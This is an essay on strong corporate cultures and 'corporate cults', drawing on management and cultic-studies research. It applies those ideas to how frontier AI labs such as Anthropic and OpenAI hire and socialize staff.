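# Strong Corporate Cultures, "Corporate Cults" and Frontier AI Labs

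## What counts as a strong culture and what counts as a cult

A strong corporate culture is a set of norms and values that people in a company widely share and strongly hold. Some such cultures are so intense that observers compare the company to a cult. "Corporate cult" is a common label for these companies, but people mean quite different things by it. Management scholars, sociologists and psychologists have argued about them since the 1980s. Much of the argument is about when an intense mission suppresses dissent or distorts judgment.

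Some admirers of Disney have called it cult-like. At Disneyland, employees are "cast members", customers are "guests", and a job is a "part" in a "performance". Disney required every new employee to take an orientation course, Disney Traditions, which taught that the company's business is to make people happy. Collins (1995), in *Building Companies to Last*, an article drawn from the management book *Built to Last*, described all this under the heading "Build a cult-like culture" and recommended it to smaller firms. A psychologist who studies cults could see grounds for worry in the same private vocabulary and orientation course. Both would have the facts right but would disagree about what makes something a cult.

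The same disagreement arises over frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models inside a much larger advertising business. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok models and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

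### Culture as a set of norms

Scholars have never agreed on what organizational culture is. Chatman and O'Reilly (2016) argued that this confusion had caused the field to stagnate, and proposed studying culture as the norms of a group. *Leading by Leveraging Culture* (Chatman and Cha, 2003) defines norms as shared standards that people accept as legitimate and use to judge whether behavior is appropriate. Norms differ from rules. For example, a company with no rule about answering messages on Sundays may still have a norm of answering them, which a new employee discovers when colleagues disapprove of an unanswered message.

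A strong culture is usually defined as one whose norms are widely shared and strongly held, a definition that goes back to a 1996 paper by O'Reilly and Chatman. *Parsing organizational culture* (Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2014) calls the first part culture consensus, meaning how far members agree about a broad set of norms, and the second norm intensity, meaning how forcefully they hold a particular norm. It also distinguishes norm content, which is what a norm requires of people.

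A company can have intensity without consensus, or the reverse. If the accountants and factory managers prize attention to detail while the research department attaches no value to it, the company has intensity without consensus, which Chatman and colleagues call "warring factions". If everyone knows what top management values but nobody much minds when a colleague ignores it, the company has consensus without intensity, a "vacuous" culture. A strong culture doesn't have to be intense about everything. It typically has one or two central norms, and the sign of intensity is that members predictably tell one another when somebody falls short.

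A norm's content matters because conforming to it does not always make people behave alike. At the chipmaker Intel, the norm was "constructive confrontation", and Andy Grove, a former chief executive, described employees arguing ferociously over ideas. They felt strongly that they ought to argue, though an outsider who counted the arguments might conclude that Intel had a weak culture. So a strong culture does not necessarily silence people. However, this example relies on Grove's own description, and a chief executive may not know how safe a junior engineer felt in contradicting him.

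Measures of a culture's strength can also mislead. Organizational psychologists usually give employees a questionnaire about a norm and measure how much the answers vary. The business scholars Kotter and Heskett, in a well-known study of 207 large firms, instead asked outsiders whether managers commonly spoke of the company's style, whether it had a creed that it pressed managers to follow, and whether its policies outlasted the current chief executive. The sociologist Jesper Sørensen later pointed out that such answers do not directly measure whether employees agree with each other, so a company can be famous for its culture even when many of its employees disagree about it.

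Strong corporate cultures are compared to cults partly because their methods overlap. In an earlier article, O'Reilly compared organizations with strong cultures, from cults and religious bodies to business firms, and found that they all used the same techniques to produce commitment. People make small commitments that grow, managers use symbols to explain why the work matters, fellow workers send consistent cues about how to behave, and recognition and approval serve as rewards. If he is right, we can conclude from these techniques that a company has a strong culture, but very little about whether it is a cult.

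### "Cult-like" as praise

For many managers the word is a compliment. Jim Collins and Jerry Porras, whose *Built to Last* compared long-lived "visionary" companies with less successful rivals, listed a cult-like culture among the things that set the visionary companies apart. (How well that finding holds up is a separate matter.) Yohn (2019), in *Should Company Culture Be Like a Cult*, summarizes the four features they had in mind:

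- a fervently held ideology;
- indoctrination, which in practice means the way a company trains and inducts new people;
- tightness of fit, so that a person either fits very well or does not fit at all;
- elitism, a sense of belonging to something special and superior.

Their examples were Nordstrom, IBM, Disney and Procter & Gamble. In *Looking Back at the "Cult-like Cultures" Principle*, West quotes with some discomfort the line that employees who do not fit "are ejected like a virus". Collins gives a more ordinary example, Granite Rock, a rock-and-asphalt business in California. Anyone who did not accept the owners' ideology of quality, service and fairness did not belong there, however much business they brought in.

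This differs from what most people mean by a cult in two ways. First, people are devoted to an ideology rather than a person. Collins compares a charismatic visionary to someone who can tell the time, and prefers a founder who builds a clock that keeps running after the founder is dead. Second, only the ideology is meant to be fixed. At Manco, a tape company in Cleveland, people walked the halls in duck costumes and had wide latitude to act without approval, as long as they kept to a few core values.

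Still, a humane company and a frightening one could both have all four features. The features leave out a great deal, including whether an employee may question the core ideology itself, whether the company tells recruits the truth, and how hard it is to leave.

### The critics' corporate cult

Organizational critics turned the managers' compliment into an accusation. The fullest version is Tourish and Pinnington's *Transformational leadership, corporate cultism and the spirituality paradigm* (2002), which criticizes a popular theory of leadership. In this theory, a "transactional" leader bargains with followers, who keep their own goals, while a "transformational" leader changes followers' goals to match the organization's. Transformational leadership involves charisma, a compelling vision, intellectual stimulation, personal consideration for followers and a common culture, and Tourish and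 Pinnington match each of these with something cults do.

The most interesting match is between personal consideration and "love bombing", in which cults shower a recruit with attention and praise until the recruit's resistance wears down. Tourish and Pinnington argue that a boss's kindness turns into manipulation when one side holds the power and treats dissent as subversion.

"Transformational Leadership, Corporate Cultism and the Spirituality Paradigm" borrows its definition of a cult from the American Family Foundation, a cult-research organization. The definition has three parts: excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing; unethical manipulation or coercion; and the pursuit of the leaders' goals with actual or possible harm to members, families or the community. It depends more on what a group does than on what it believes. The paper also treats cultism as a continuum along which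 a group can move, and says that transformational leadership no more makes a company a cult than one episode of drunkenness makes someone an alcoholic. This is sensible, but the paper compares a theory of leadership with a list of cult traits, and a resemblance between the two doesn't show how far along the continuum any actual company is.

Arnott's *Corporate Cults* makes a looser version of the charge. It claims that many corporations use the same controlling tactics as cults, and that their employees give up vacations, family time and finally their identities. It identifies cults by three traits: devotion, charismatic leadership and separation from community. Tourish (2000), in *Book Review: Corporate Cults*, was scathing about the book despite making a similar charge. Tourish objected that Arnott treated childcare, gyms and evenings out with colleagues as lures, though Jonestown offered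 its members no gym. By Arnott's standard, Tourish argued, most organizations are cults and the word explains nothing. Arnott also offered a 20-item survey to measure the three traits, but gave no data to show that it worked.

Other critics put more weight on how a company handles disagreement. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, lists signs of a corporate cult that include punishing dissenters swiftly, defining the company against hostile outsiders, and putting work before family. The first two are better evidence than long hours because they are less common in ordinary busy offices.

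### What researchers of cults mean

Cultic studies, the field that examines cults, starts from a much darker subject, the "thought reform" programs by which Chinese Communists in the 1950s tried to remake people's beliefs. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied these programs and, in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), drew from them eight themes for judging any environment. He called the extreme case "ideological totalism".

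| Theme | What it means |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls communication: what members see, hear, read and say, and in the end what they admit to themselves |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders provoke behavior and feelings that seem spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose |
| Demand for purity | The world splits into absolute good and absolute evil, and members feel constant guilt because nobody can be pure |
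| Cult of confession | Members must expose their private thoughts and faults, and the group claims to own them |
| Sacred science | The basic doctrine is beyond question and also claims scientific certainty |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases close off hard questions, which Lifton calls "thought-terminating" clichés |
| Doctrine over person | When experience contradicts the doctrine, the member must distrust the experience |
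| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist |

Lifton follows this list with a warning that people often skip when they apply it to companies. He says that easy comparisons mislead, that no environment is completely totalist, and that many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs. Every group has its jargon, for example. Some environments come close to totalism while keeping other paths open, and Lifton thought these could be unusually rewarding. Finding three or four of the signs in a company is therefore weak evidence that it is a cult. How far each theme goes, and whether a person can get away from it, matter more.

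Thirty years later, Lifton's *Cult Formation* (1991) gave a shorter list of three marks of a cult: a charismatic leader becomes an object of worship as the group's founding principles lose their power, the group uses thought reform, and the leader and inner circle exploit members economically, sexually or otherwise. The first mark is nearly the opposite of what Collins admired, since he wanted principles that outlive the founder. Lifton also describes deception of outsiders, as when fundraisers conceal which group they belong to because they believe it is acceptable to mislead people who have not seen the light.

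The sociologist Janja Lalich wanted to know why members stay, and why some act against their own interests. Lalich had been a high-ranking member of a radical political group, the Democratic Workers Party, and compared it with Heaven's Gate, the group whose leader and 38 followers killed themselves in California in 1997. Lalich (2004), in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, finds four interlocking parts in such groups:

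1. charismatic authority, an emotional bond that makes the leader's actions seem legitimate;
2. a transcendent belief system, which explains past, present and future and prescribes how members must transform themselves;
3. systems of control, meaning the visible rules;
4. systems of influence, meaning the pressure that members put on one another.

Together the four parts form what Lalich calls a self-sealing system, in which nothing can count as evidence against the belief. Heaven's Gate taught that its members would change physically and board a spacecraft. When one of its two leaders, Bonnie Nettles, died of cancer, the other, Marshall Applewhite, revised the doctrine and the group carried on, as Lalich recounts in *Cults Today*. By that stage a committed member needs few orders. Followers at Heaven's Gate asked themselves what their "Older Member" would have them do, and did it. This was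 "bounded choice", in that they still made choices, but only among options that the group's beliefs allowed, and life outside had become impossible to imagine.

In this case, skeptical followers drifted away or the group ejected them, and pressure on those who remained worked better as resistance dwindled. *Built to Last* praises a similar sorting in companies, which it calls tightness of fit. A company that sheds everyone who doubts its ideology may be preserving its core, as Collins and Porras say, but it is also losing the people most likely to notice a mistake.

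The cultic-studies account adds four things that the managers' version lacks: belief closed to correction, deception, punishment for doubt, and heavy losses for members who leave. Lalich built the model from two groups that she already counted as cults, so it can describe how such groups hold people, but without a comparison group it cannot show how often a harmless organization has the same four parts. Transcendent beliefs alone don't distinguish cults either, because religions and philosophies in general promote them, as Lalich and McLaren note in *Transcendent Belief System*, even though in cults the belief typically attracts and keeps followers more than the leader does. Lalich's short definition of a cult is much broader than the model. It requires only shared commitment to a charismatic leader, a transcendent ideology and a high level of commitment, and it covers groups that Lalich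 herself would call benign.

### Why many scholars of religion avoid the word

Most sociologists and historians of religion would prefer that people not use the word "cult". It once meant a system of religious veneration, as San Diego State University's *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* explains, but now mainly means a religion that people regard as unorthodox or spurious. Richardson (1993), in *Definitions of Cult*, traced the word's shift from the sociologist Ernst Troeltsch's technical vocabulary to popular usage. Atla's *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading* cites a 1999 encyclopedia of world religions, which gives "new religious movement" as the generally accepted term for what people call a cult, "often with pejorative connotations". ReligionLink's *Don't call it a cult* cites the religion scholar Megan Goodwin, who argues that the label often marks a community as a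 legitimate target for state surveillance and violence. In LSE's *The C Word* (2024), Thomas and Graham-Hyde raise the issue again, decades after the discussion seemed over, while documentaries and newspapers still use the word as an insult.

Another objection to the word "cult" is that it sorts groups badly. Beckford's *Cults and normal religions* shows that many supposed marks of a cult appear in ordinary religions, while some so-called cults have very few of them. The Conversation's *Why the label cult gets in the way of understanding new religions* adds that the Catholic Church and the US Marine Corps also depend on strict discipline and obedience, and that nobody has shown that religious groups can "brainwash" people in the sense of changing their brain cells. Requiring a change in brain cells is an oddly strict test, because Lifton and Lalich describe social pressure, which can trap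 people without any special effect on the brain.

Lalich still uses the word "cult". The usual replacement, "new religious movement", does not fit a group that is not religious, and Lalich thinks softer names make it harder for former members to understand what happened to them. The first point seems plainly right for companies. The fear of persecution also has less force when the target is a large corporation rather than a small religious minority. But Beckford's complaint still applies. A critic who calls a company a cult because its staff are devoted and talk alike needs to say more, because the same would be true of a good hospital.

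### A monastery, an army unit, a sales network and a startup

A Benedictine monastery has nearly everything on the managers' list: a fervent ideology, a long induction and a very tight fit. It is also separate from the surrounding community, as Arnott requires, and it practises confession and reveres doctrine, which are both among Lifton's themes. But a novice spends at least a year in the house before taking vows, knows what the life involves, and can leave. The abbot governs under a written rule that is many centuries old. An honest monastery therefore lacks the deception and exploitation of the cultic-studies definition, even though leaving late in life, with no property and few outside ties, could be very hard for a monk. A monastery whose abbot hid abuses and shunned anyone who asked about them would meet the definition, though it would look the same from outside.

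Of the four, the army unit has the harshest formal penalty for leaving, since a soldier who walks out can go to prison. It also has jargon, hard training and pride in belonging. But authority in the unit comes from law and rank, commanders rotate, and a soldier who obeys every order may privately think the war is a mistake. Harsh penalties for leaving and strict obedience do not make a group a cult if it does not also demand belief.

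Sales networks, whose members sell a product and recruit others to sell it, give nearly the opposite result. A network that signs up anyone willing to pay has no tightness of fit, and its members live at home, often with another job, so the managers' definition mostly doesn't cover it. Arnott's test also fits poorly, because members stay in their community and try to sell to it. Even so, Lalich has a separate category for "commercial, multi-marketing cults", marked by a lavish leader who claims to have found the way, costly seminars, deceptive selling, guilt and financial control. Tourish found it notable that Arnott's book never mentioned Amway, which the review called one of the best-known businesses to cause concern. This doesn't make every sales network a cult, but a definition built around offices, perks and long hours can miss the kind of business that worries cult researchers most.

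An ordinary startup of, say, thirty people who have an admired founder and a mission and work weekends could pass the managers' test within a year and Arnott's soon after. It would usually not meet the cultic-studies definition, because customers can decline to buy, investors ask for numbers, and an unhappy engineer can find another job and keep their friends. That could change without the employees becoming any more devoted if the founder began to treat bad sales figures as disloyalty, hid them from investors, and arranged the stock so that anyone who quit lost most of it.

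## Control through beliefs and feelings in engineering firms

Sociologists use the term normative control for getting work out of people by shaping what they believe and feel, which employers can do as well as giving orders and paying wages. In 1961 Amitai Etzioni distinguished it from coercive and utilitarian control. Prisons rely on coercive control, meaning force or the threat of it, and inmates usually resent it. Factories rely on utilitarian control, chiefly wages, and workers weigh the money against the effort. Churches and political parties rely on normative control, which works through esteem, ritual and symbols, and members comply because they think complying is right.

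Most companies combine wages with some normative control, which works through employees' beliefs and feelings. If employees agreed only to work for wages, an engineer who thought the product silly could meet their obligations by building it well. Grugulis, Dundon and Wilkinson (2000), in *Cultural control and the "culture manager"*, quote the ethnographer Gideon Kunda's definition of normative control, in which employees receive symbolic rewards in exchange for "a moral orientation to the organisation". The engineer's private opinion of the product is then part of the agreement, and doubting the product can look like breaking it.

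### Kunda's study of "Tech"

Kunda's definition came from his study of a large American computer company. The study began as a doctoral thesis at MIT, *Engineering culture* (Kunda, 1987), and became a book in 1992. The book calls the company "Tech", but most readers take it to be Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the world's biggest computer makers and later well known for its decline. For about a year in the mid-1980s, Kunda sat in on meetings and training courses in an engineering division, interviewed staff and collected internal documents.

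Tech had grown from a couple of hundred people to tens of thousands, and managers set out to teach the newcomers its formula of hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company. Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a podcast episode on the book, lists some of their methods, including choreographed messages from leaders, internal publications and trained experts on the culture. According to the official ideology, Tech hardly needed authority, because its people were responsible adults who would do what was right without a boss telling them. Anyone with a good idea was supposed to carry it out. In *Engineering Culture*, the revised edition of the book, Kunda (2006) argues that this informality hid an elaborate form of control aimed at employees' "minds and hearts".

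The company spread its ideology through what the book calls presentation rituals. At ordinary events such as a vice president's talk, a workshop for new hires or a project team's meeting, someone presented the company's view of itself and the audience was expected to join in. Engineers had to use the culture's language in front of colleagues, and often had to apply it to their own work. If someone made a sour remark, others might laugh, argue or treat it as a sign of personal trouble before the meeting continued.

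Some engineers embraced the role the company offered them and talked warmly about Tech. The same people could also distance themselves from it by mocking the slogans or explaining to Kunda what was "really" going on. Kunda calls these behaviors "role embracement" and "role distancing", terms he borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Tech tolerated much of the distancing. Because its ideology valued openness, an engineer who joked about the culture could seem even more at home in it.

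Most of them ended up ambivalent. They enjoyed the work and were proud of it, but they were never quite sure which of their feelings were their own, and they worried about how much of themselves they had given up. They talked constantly about burnout, and told stories about colleagues who had broken down or lost their marriages. These stories were warnings but also, a little, war stories. Grugulis and colleagues repeat a joke from the book that "you can choose which twenty hours of the day you work".

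*Engineering Culture*, by Kunda's own short account, addresses two camps. Admirers said that the culture drove employees to self-fulfilment, and critics saw a tyrannical attempt to get into their heads. Neither description fits the engineers at Tech very well, since they understood the culture too well to be brainwashed but were too involved in it to be simply fulfilled. Because the study covers one division of one firm, it can't show how much of the burnout came from the culture. Engineers in a booming industry might have worked themselves sick even at a company with little or no ideology.

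Tech used its rituals to win the commitment of engineers and managers. Secretaries and temporary workers got much less of the ideology and mostly worked for the paycheck. Normative control takes a lot of resources, and companies tend to use it on people whose work is hard for a boss to check.

### How commitment builds up

A British company illustrates the four techniques that O'Reilly found in both cults and business firms. Grugulis and colleagues studied "ConsultancyCo", a Manchester firm of about 150 people that sold software for telephone, computer and security systems. Twelve friends started it in 1993, and by 1998 it employed a full-time "culture manager" with a budget of £250,000.

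Participation builds commitment in small steps. People who freely agree to a minor request have to explain to themselves why they did, and the easiest explanation is that they care. That makes the next request harder to refuse. At ConsultancyCo, engineers and consultants helped write the bids for new contracts, including the delivery dates, so when a deadline meant working through the night, they were keeping a promise they had helped make. Grugulis and colleagues think this probably made people more willing to work the hours, which seems right, since they would have complained more about the same date if a manager had imposed it.

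ConsultancyCo used symbolic management, O'Reilly's second technique, in an induction video with almost no speech. The video showed people waving in the office and at parties, while a pop song played about searching for the hero inside yourself and words such as "Enthusiasm" and "Respect" appeared in capitals. It ended with the same people selling the firm's services at a trade fair, plainly presenting the fun and the selling to new employees as one activity.

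Newcomers also learn what is normal from their colleagues, and they learn fastest when their colleagues all agree. ConsultancyCo managed most of this deliberately. Staff wore fancy dress to company parties and to training. The culture manager kept in touch with people who worked elsewhere, and one consultant in South Africa had spoken to her twice and to the founder once by mid-morning.

ConsultancyCo's rewards went beyond pay. It announced big contracts, known as "big elephants", at team briefings, and the founder congratulated people in person. It also awarded a foam brick each month for a comic failure, once to a director who had locked himself in a toilet at an unfamiliar office. Pay was good, but the firm kept its pay scales secret and let people believe it rewarded them individually. The finance director asked the researchers not to show the scales even to the culture manager.

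In a survey, 89% of staff called themselves fully committed and 95% thought their colleagues were. Grugulis and colleagues caution that the firm's fast growth, recent pay rise or interesting work could explain these figures.

### Colleagues as supervisors

At Tech and ConsultancyCo, managers ran the culture. In 1993, the communication scholar James Barker described a company that had instead replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams, a small manufacturer of electronic circuit boards he called ISE Communications. Each team first discussed and agreed on values, such as getting orders out on time and taking personal responsibility. These values turned into norms, so that a good team member stayed late when an order was behind. When workers joined who had missed the original discussions, the teams wrote the norms down as rules, with penalties for lateness and absence.

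Workers found the new arrangement stricter than the old one, because their teammates were always in the room, while a supervisor had sometimes been away. It was also harder to object to a rule that their own friends had agreed on. Barker called this "concertive control".

*A holistic view on the opportunities and threats of normative control*, a review of 79 articles, also cites Barker's research as evidence that employees became more competent and felt more responsible. These benefits don't rule out harm. Nobody at ISE had ordered the strictness, which made dissent difficult because an unhappy worker had no boss to blame or appeal to.

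### Breaking and rebuilding a sense of self at Amway

Amway sells household goods through a network of distributors who are not employees. It cannot order them to do much, so it depends heavily on what they think of themselves. Michael Pratt, an organizational researcher who joined as a distributor, described in 2000 how this works.

Pratt called the first step "sensebreaking". A mentor asks the recruit to name a dream, perhaps a bigger house or freedom from a dull job, and to dwell on how far away it is. A recruit who had been fairly content then notices a gap between who they are and who they want to be. The mentor fills this gap through "sensegiving", explaining with the help of tapes, books and meetings that Amway is the way to achieve the dream. The mentor also encourages the recruit to spend time with believers and less time with people who criticize the business.

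When both moves succeed, members come to define themselves through Amway. When either fails, they may drift away, turn against the organization or stay in it with mixed feelings. The last two results show that members can resist the method. Nor is it peculiar to Amway, since medical schools and armies also unsettle newcomers before giving them a new identity. Ashforth (2008) made cycles of sensebreaking and sensegiving part of a general model of how people come to identify with organizations, teams and occupations. The advice about friends is the worrying part of Pratt's account, because a distributor who avoids skeptics has nobody left to question the dream.

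### Whether employees see through it

The harshest critic of strong-culture programs was Hugh Willmott, a British management scholar, in a 1993 essay whose title borrowed the slogans of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Willmott argued that these programs promise employees autonomy but let them use it only to serve the company's values. Employees feel free because they make choices, but the program has crowded out the rival values they could have used to judge those choices. In Willmott's view, this makes the program manipulative, whereas ordinary persuasion leaves people aware of the opposing case.

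Other scholars replied that employees are not "cultural dopes", a phrase Grugulis and colleagues quote, and that they notice when a company's behavior doesn't match its talk. For example, the British bank TSB announced 5,000 redundancies shortly after launching a program to build an "achievement oriented culture". Some skeptics go further and describe an informed bargain in which employees accept some control in return for pleasant working conditions. *A holistic view on the opportunities and threats of normative control* attributes this idea to a 2004 paper by Rosenthal.

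The evidence from ConsultancyCo partly supports the skeptics. Many of its staff knew what the parties were for and approved of them. One had come from a utility where managers told people to look busy when somebody senior was due. At ConsultancyCo he was free to experiment with software, which was a reasonable exchange for occasionally spending an evening in a cavalier costume.

But the bargain had an unwritten condition that employees appear enthusiastic. Seeing through a culture doesn't protect them much if the company punishes them for showing it. While the researchers were there, the founder dismissed the firm's human resources director, though he had no complaint about her work. She had gone to the parties irregularly and without enthusiasm, and the other directors thought her a "procedures person" and not a people person. When appraisals later went round in envelopes marked "confidential",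 several employees were afraid that they too were losing their jobs. The directors also saw the survey, and although the results were glowing, they all reacted with surprise and hostility to the two people who did not trust management and the nine who were unsure.

Peter Fleming and André Spicer (2003) responded differently, accepting that many employees are cynical about the company's culture but arguing that cynicism changes little. Someone who privately mocks the mission feels independent but still works as a believer would. One of their examples is a McDonald's worker who, under the uniform, wears a T-shirt insulting the company. The shirt may even help the company by making the job bearable.

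They seem right about output but less so about judgment. A cynic can still look at the company from outside its beliefs and resign, warn a friend or talk to a regulator, whereas a true believer may not see that anything is wrong. But the company learns nothing from the cynic's doubts if the cynic keeps quiet.

More recent critics argue that control no longer requires conformity. Some companies invite employees to bring their "authentic" selves to work and make productive use of their quirks. If so, an office full of eccentrics isn't evidence against normative control. The obvious weakness of this argument is that it counts both uniformity and variety as signs of control, so it's unclear what would count against it. Evidence on normative control in general is limited. *A holistic view on the opportunities and threats of normative control* covers studies that were mostly theoretical until the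 2000s and have mostly been qualitative since. Qualitative studies are good at showing how control feels, but they can't show how often it goes wrong.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI select and socialize staff

Axios' *Scoop* reported in August 2026 that every candidate at Anthropic goes through a "culture interview" with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers have suggested questions but no full script, which could explain the difference. Two former employees said the question was not part of the interview in their time. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, place it in 2025, although Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei,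 has said the company had some kind of culture interview from the first day.

A Washington Post investigation of November 2026, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), found that Anthropic used the interview even for back-office and policy jobs. Tech had concentrated on a narrower group, engineers and managers. The Post also saw a text message in which an Anthropic hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that the interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

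That text is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was a joke, and people inside real cults don't usually make that joke to outsiders. But Kunda's engineers made similar jokes and went on working. The text shows that one insider saw the resemblance and felt free to mention it. It doesn't show whether someone could safely have disagreed with the company.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is a former junior employee's account of October 2022 to May 2023, when the company had about forty people in its office. Ivan Vendrov warns that he wrote little down at the time, that the dialogue gives the gist rather than the exact words, that he changed identifying details, and that intense moments are overrepresented because he remembers them best. He says the account is not a description of "what Anthropic is like". The company has since grown to 3,500 employees.

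Several scenes closely match O'Reilly's techniques. In one, a recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. He found it "a bit ambiguous" whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes. This was a large commitment to make before his first day of work. If the job did depend on it, the pledge was more an unstated condition of employment than a gift.

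It could either discourage or encourage dissent. A person who has given up a fortune for a cause has a strong reason to keep believing in it, but they also have less to lose if they criticize the company and the stock falls. An employee who stood to keep everything would have more to lose by criticizing the company, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes that problem much bigger.

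The memoir also gives an example of symbolic management. The company surprised its staff one evening with a sushi chef, and the next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Nobody had broken a rule, but he was showing staff what sort of people they were supposed to be. Leaders still give this kind of work a lot of attention, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, says he spends up to 40% of his time on company culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*).

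One cue from colleagues came at lunch, when someone said that they were all there because they worried about "x-risk", the risk that AI could destroy humanity. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. There was an awkward pause, a nod and a change of subject. Many of these people were frightened of AI before they applied, so Pratt's sensebreaking had presumably already happened. In that case the company only had to offer them something to do about their fear, without unsettling them first.

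Vendrov soon doubted that the company's research would work on more powerful systems, and he disliked the commercial projects. He did not report threats or punishment for saying so, and he found the leadership "very responsive to criticism". He fell silent because he kept losing the argument. He felt that the work was wrong, but his brilliant colleagues had persuasive answers, so he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. This looks like a mild case of Lifton's "doctrine over person". It is also what a reasonable person does when cleverer people disagree with him, and Vendrov knew that he was too fond of his own grand theories. The two must be very hard to tell apart from the inside. A company with nothing to hide could still lose good objections in this way, because its employees argue well and the objector can't yet put the point into words.

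When he told his manager that he was not getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested that he work more hours so that he could do those as well. Grugulis and colleagues found the same arrangement at ConsultancyCo, where employees got autonomy only in addition to an excessive amount of other work.

OpenAI has tied rewards to belief more directly. In 2020 the journalist Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that the company linked pay to how well employees absorbed its charter, a short public statement of its mission and principles. The criteria for one level of seniority included understanding and internalizing the charter, and those for a higher level included holding colleagues to it, so promotion depended partly on the kind of peer enforcement Barker described. The report describes OpenAI when it was a small laboratory, so it is poor evidence of how the company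 pays people today.

In 2025, when Meta was trying to hire researchers away from OpenAI with enormous pay packages, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used terms close to Etzioni's categories. He told staff in a message that Wired published that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He had an interest in saying so, because missionaries are cheaper to keep. Several of his researchers still went to Meta.

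### Screening for fit and indoctrination

Screening selects people who already hold a belief, while indoctrination gives the belief to people who don't. The distinction is useful, but screening isn't necessarily harmless. ConsultancyCo's hiring narrowed the range of people at the firm before it tried to change anyone's mind. The firm held its graduate open day on a national charity day, when staff wore fancy dress, and the culture manager quietly noted how candidates reacted to their costumed interviewers. One manager said the firm looked for the right character first and asked about technical skills afterwards. The resulting staff was almost entirely white, and 23 of the 150 were women, most of them in junior administrative jobs.

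One reasonable test of a screening question is whether it relates to the work. Chatman argues that a culture is useful to leaders only if it is relevant to the company's strategy. Wearing a bunny costume has little to do with telephone software. Anthropic's stock question is much more relevant, because the company says it may give up revenue for safety, and employees who resisted such a decision could make it harder to carry out. Candidates also learn from the question, before they accept, that their shares might become worthless for reasons of principle. In indoctrination, people usually learn of the demands only after they have committed.

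Anyone who wants the job can still guess the right answer to this question in an interview, and Axios notes that some candidates at top AI companies pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said no, they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. If Anthropic turns such people down, it loses some candid candidates and may select partly for sincere belief and partly for skill at performing it. The interview also asks candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it, which is harder to fake and leaves more room for different answers.

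Screening applicants for commitment to the mission could strengthen some kinds of dissent. Employees who took the job because they care about safety are likely to object if managers put revenue first. They are less likely to ask whether the mission itself is mistaken, such as whether a company that fears powerful AI should be building it, because the interview filters out many of the people who would ask. A company could correct for that by hiring some people who doubt the mission and by taking employees' objections seriously when they change their minds about it. ConsultancyCo did the opposite when it dismissed a competent director for lack of enthusiasm. By then, it not only screened applicants for fit but also required employees to keep believing.

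## Whether cult-like cultures help companies perform and adapt

Companies that insist on enthusiasm usually defend this by saying that it improves performance. Jim Collins and Jerry Porras made the best-known case for this view in *Built to Last*, arguing that a cult-like culture helps distinguish great companies from good ones.

### The matched pairs in *Built to Last*

Collins and Porras spent six years studying 18 "visionary" companies, including Hewlett-Packard, 3M and Disney. The companies were nearly 100 years old on average, and Collins says their shares had done 15 times better than the stock market since 1926. An earlier bestseller, *In Search of Excellence*, had looked only at successful companies. Collins and Porras pointed out that this method could pick out traits that unsuccessful companies also share, such as having buildings. They therefore paired each visionary company with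 a decent but less successful rival of about the same age, such as Boeing with McDonnell Douglas and 3M with Norton.

*Built to Last* judged that a core ideology guided the visionary company more than its rival in 17 of the 18 pairs. Outside that ideology, the visionary companies encouraged people to experiment. 3M let employees spend 15% of their time trying out ideas. A scientist at its rival Norton, which made grinding wheels, recalled that he could work on anything "as long as it was round and had a hole in it".

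The business scholar Phil Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, objected that the evidence suffers from the halo effect, in which a general impression influences people's judgments of specific qualities. In one experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, although all had done about equally well. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change. Collins and Porras's team read more than 100 books and 3,000 documents, but many of the writers knew which companies had succeeded, and reading more sources doesn't help if they all share the same bias.

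Rosenzweig also checked how the companies did after the study ended. In the next five years, 8 of 17 visionary companies beat the S&P 500 share index, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Over ten years, 6 of 16 did, according to the investment research site CXO Advisory. Profitability rose at five companies in the first five years, fell at eleven and stayed the same at one. Rosenzweig grants that companies chosen for their success tend to do worse afterwards, but thinks these declined too far and too fast to have found the secret of lasting success.

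The share prices are weaker evidence than they look because investors in 1990 already knew that Disney was a good company and had bid up its shares. The shares could then lag even if Disney's culture was a real advantage. Profits are a fairer test, though they were also likely to decline somewhat. The halo effect is a more serious problem because it would apply even if all 18 companies had kept outperforming. A fervent ideology may still help a company, but *Built to Last* can't show that it does.

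### Strong cultures at 207 firms

Kotter and Heskett's study of 207 large firms looks more rigorous. It covered 22 industries over 11 years to 1990. According to Kirkus Reviews, they measured success by growth in net income, returns on invested capital and the rise in share prices. They found strong cultures among both good and bad performers, and at first suspected that culture and performance were unrelated. CFO reports that they eventually concluded that the good performers had cultures that adapted, and that to last, a company needs a culture that is both strong and adaptable.

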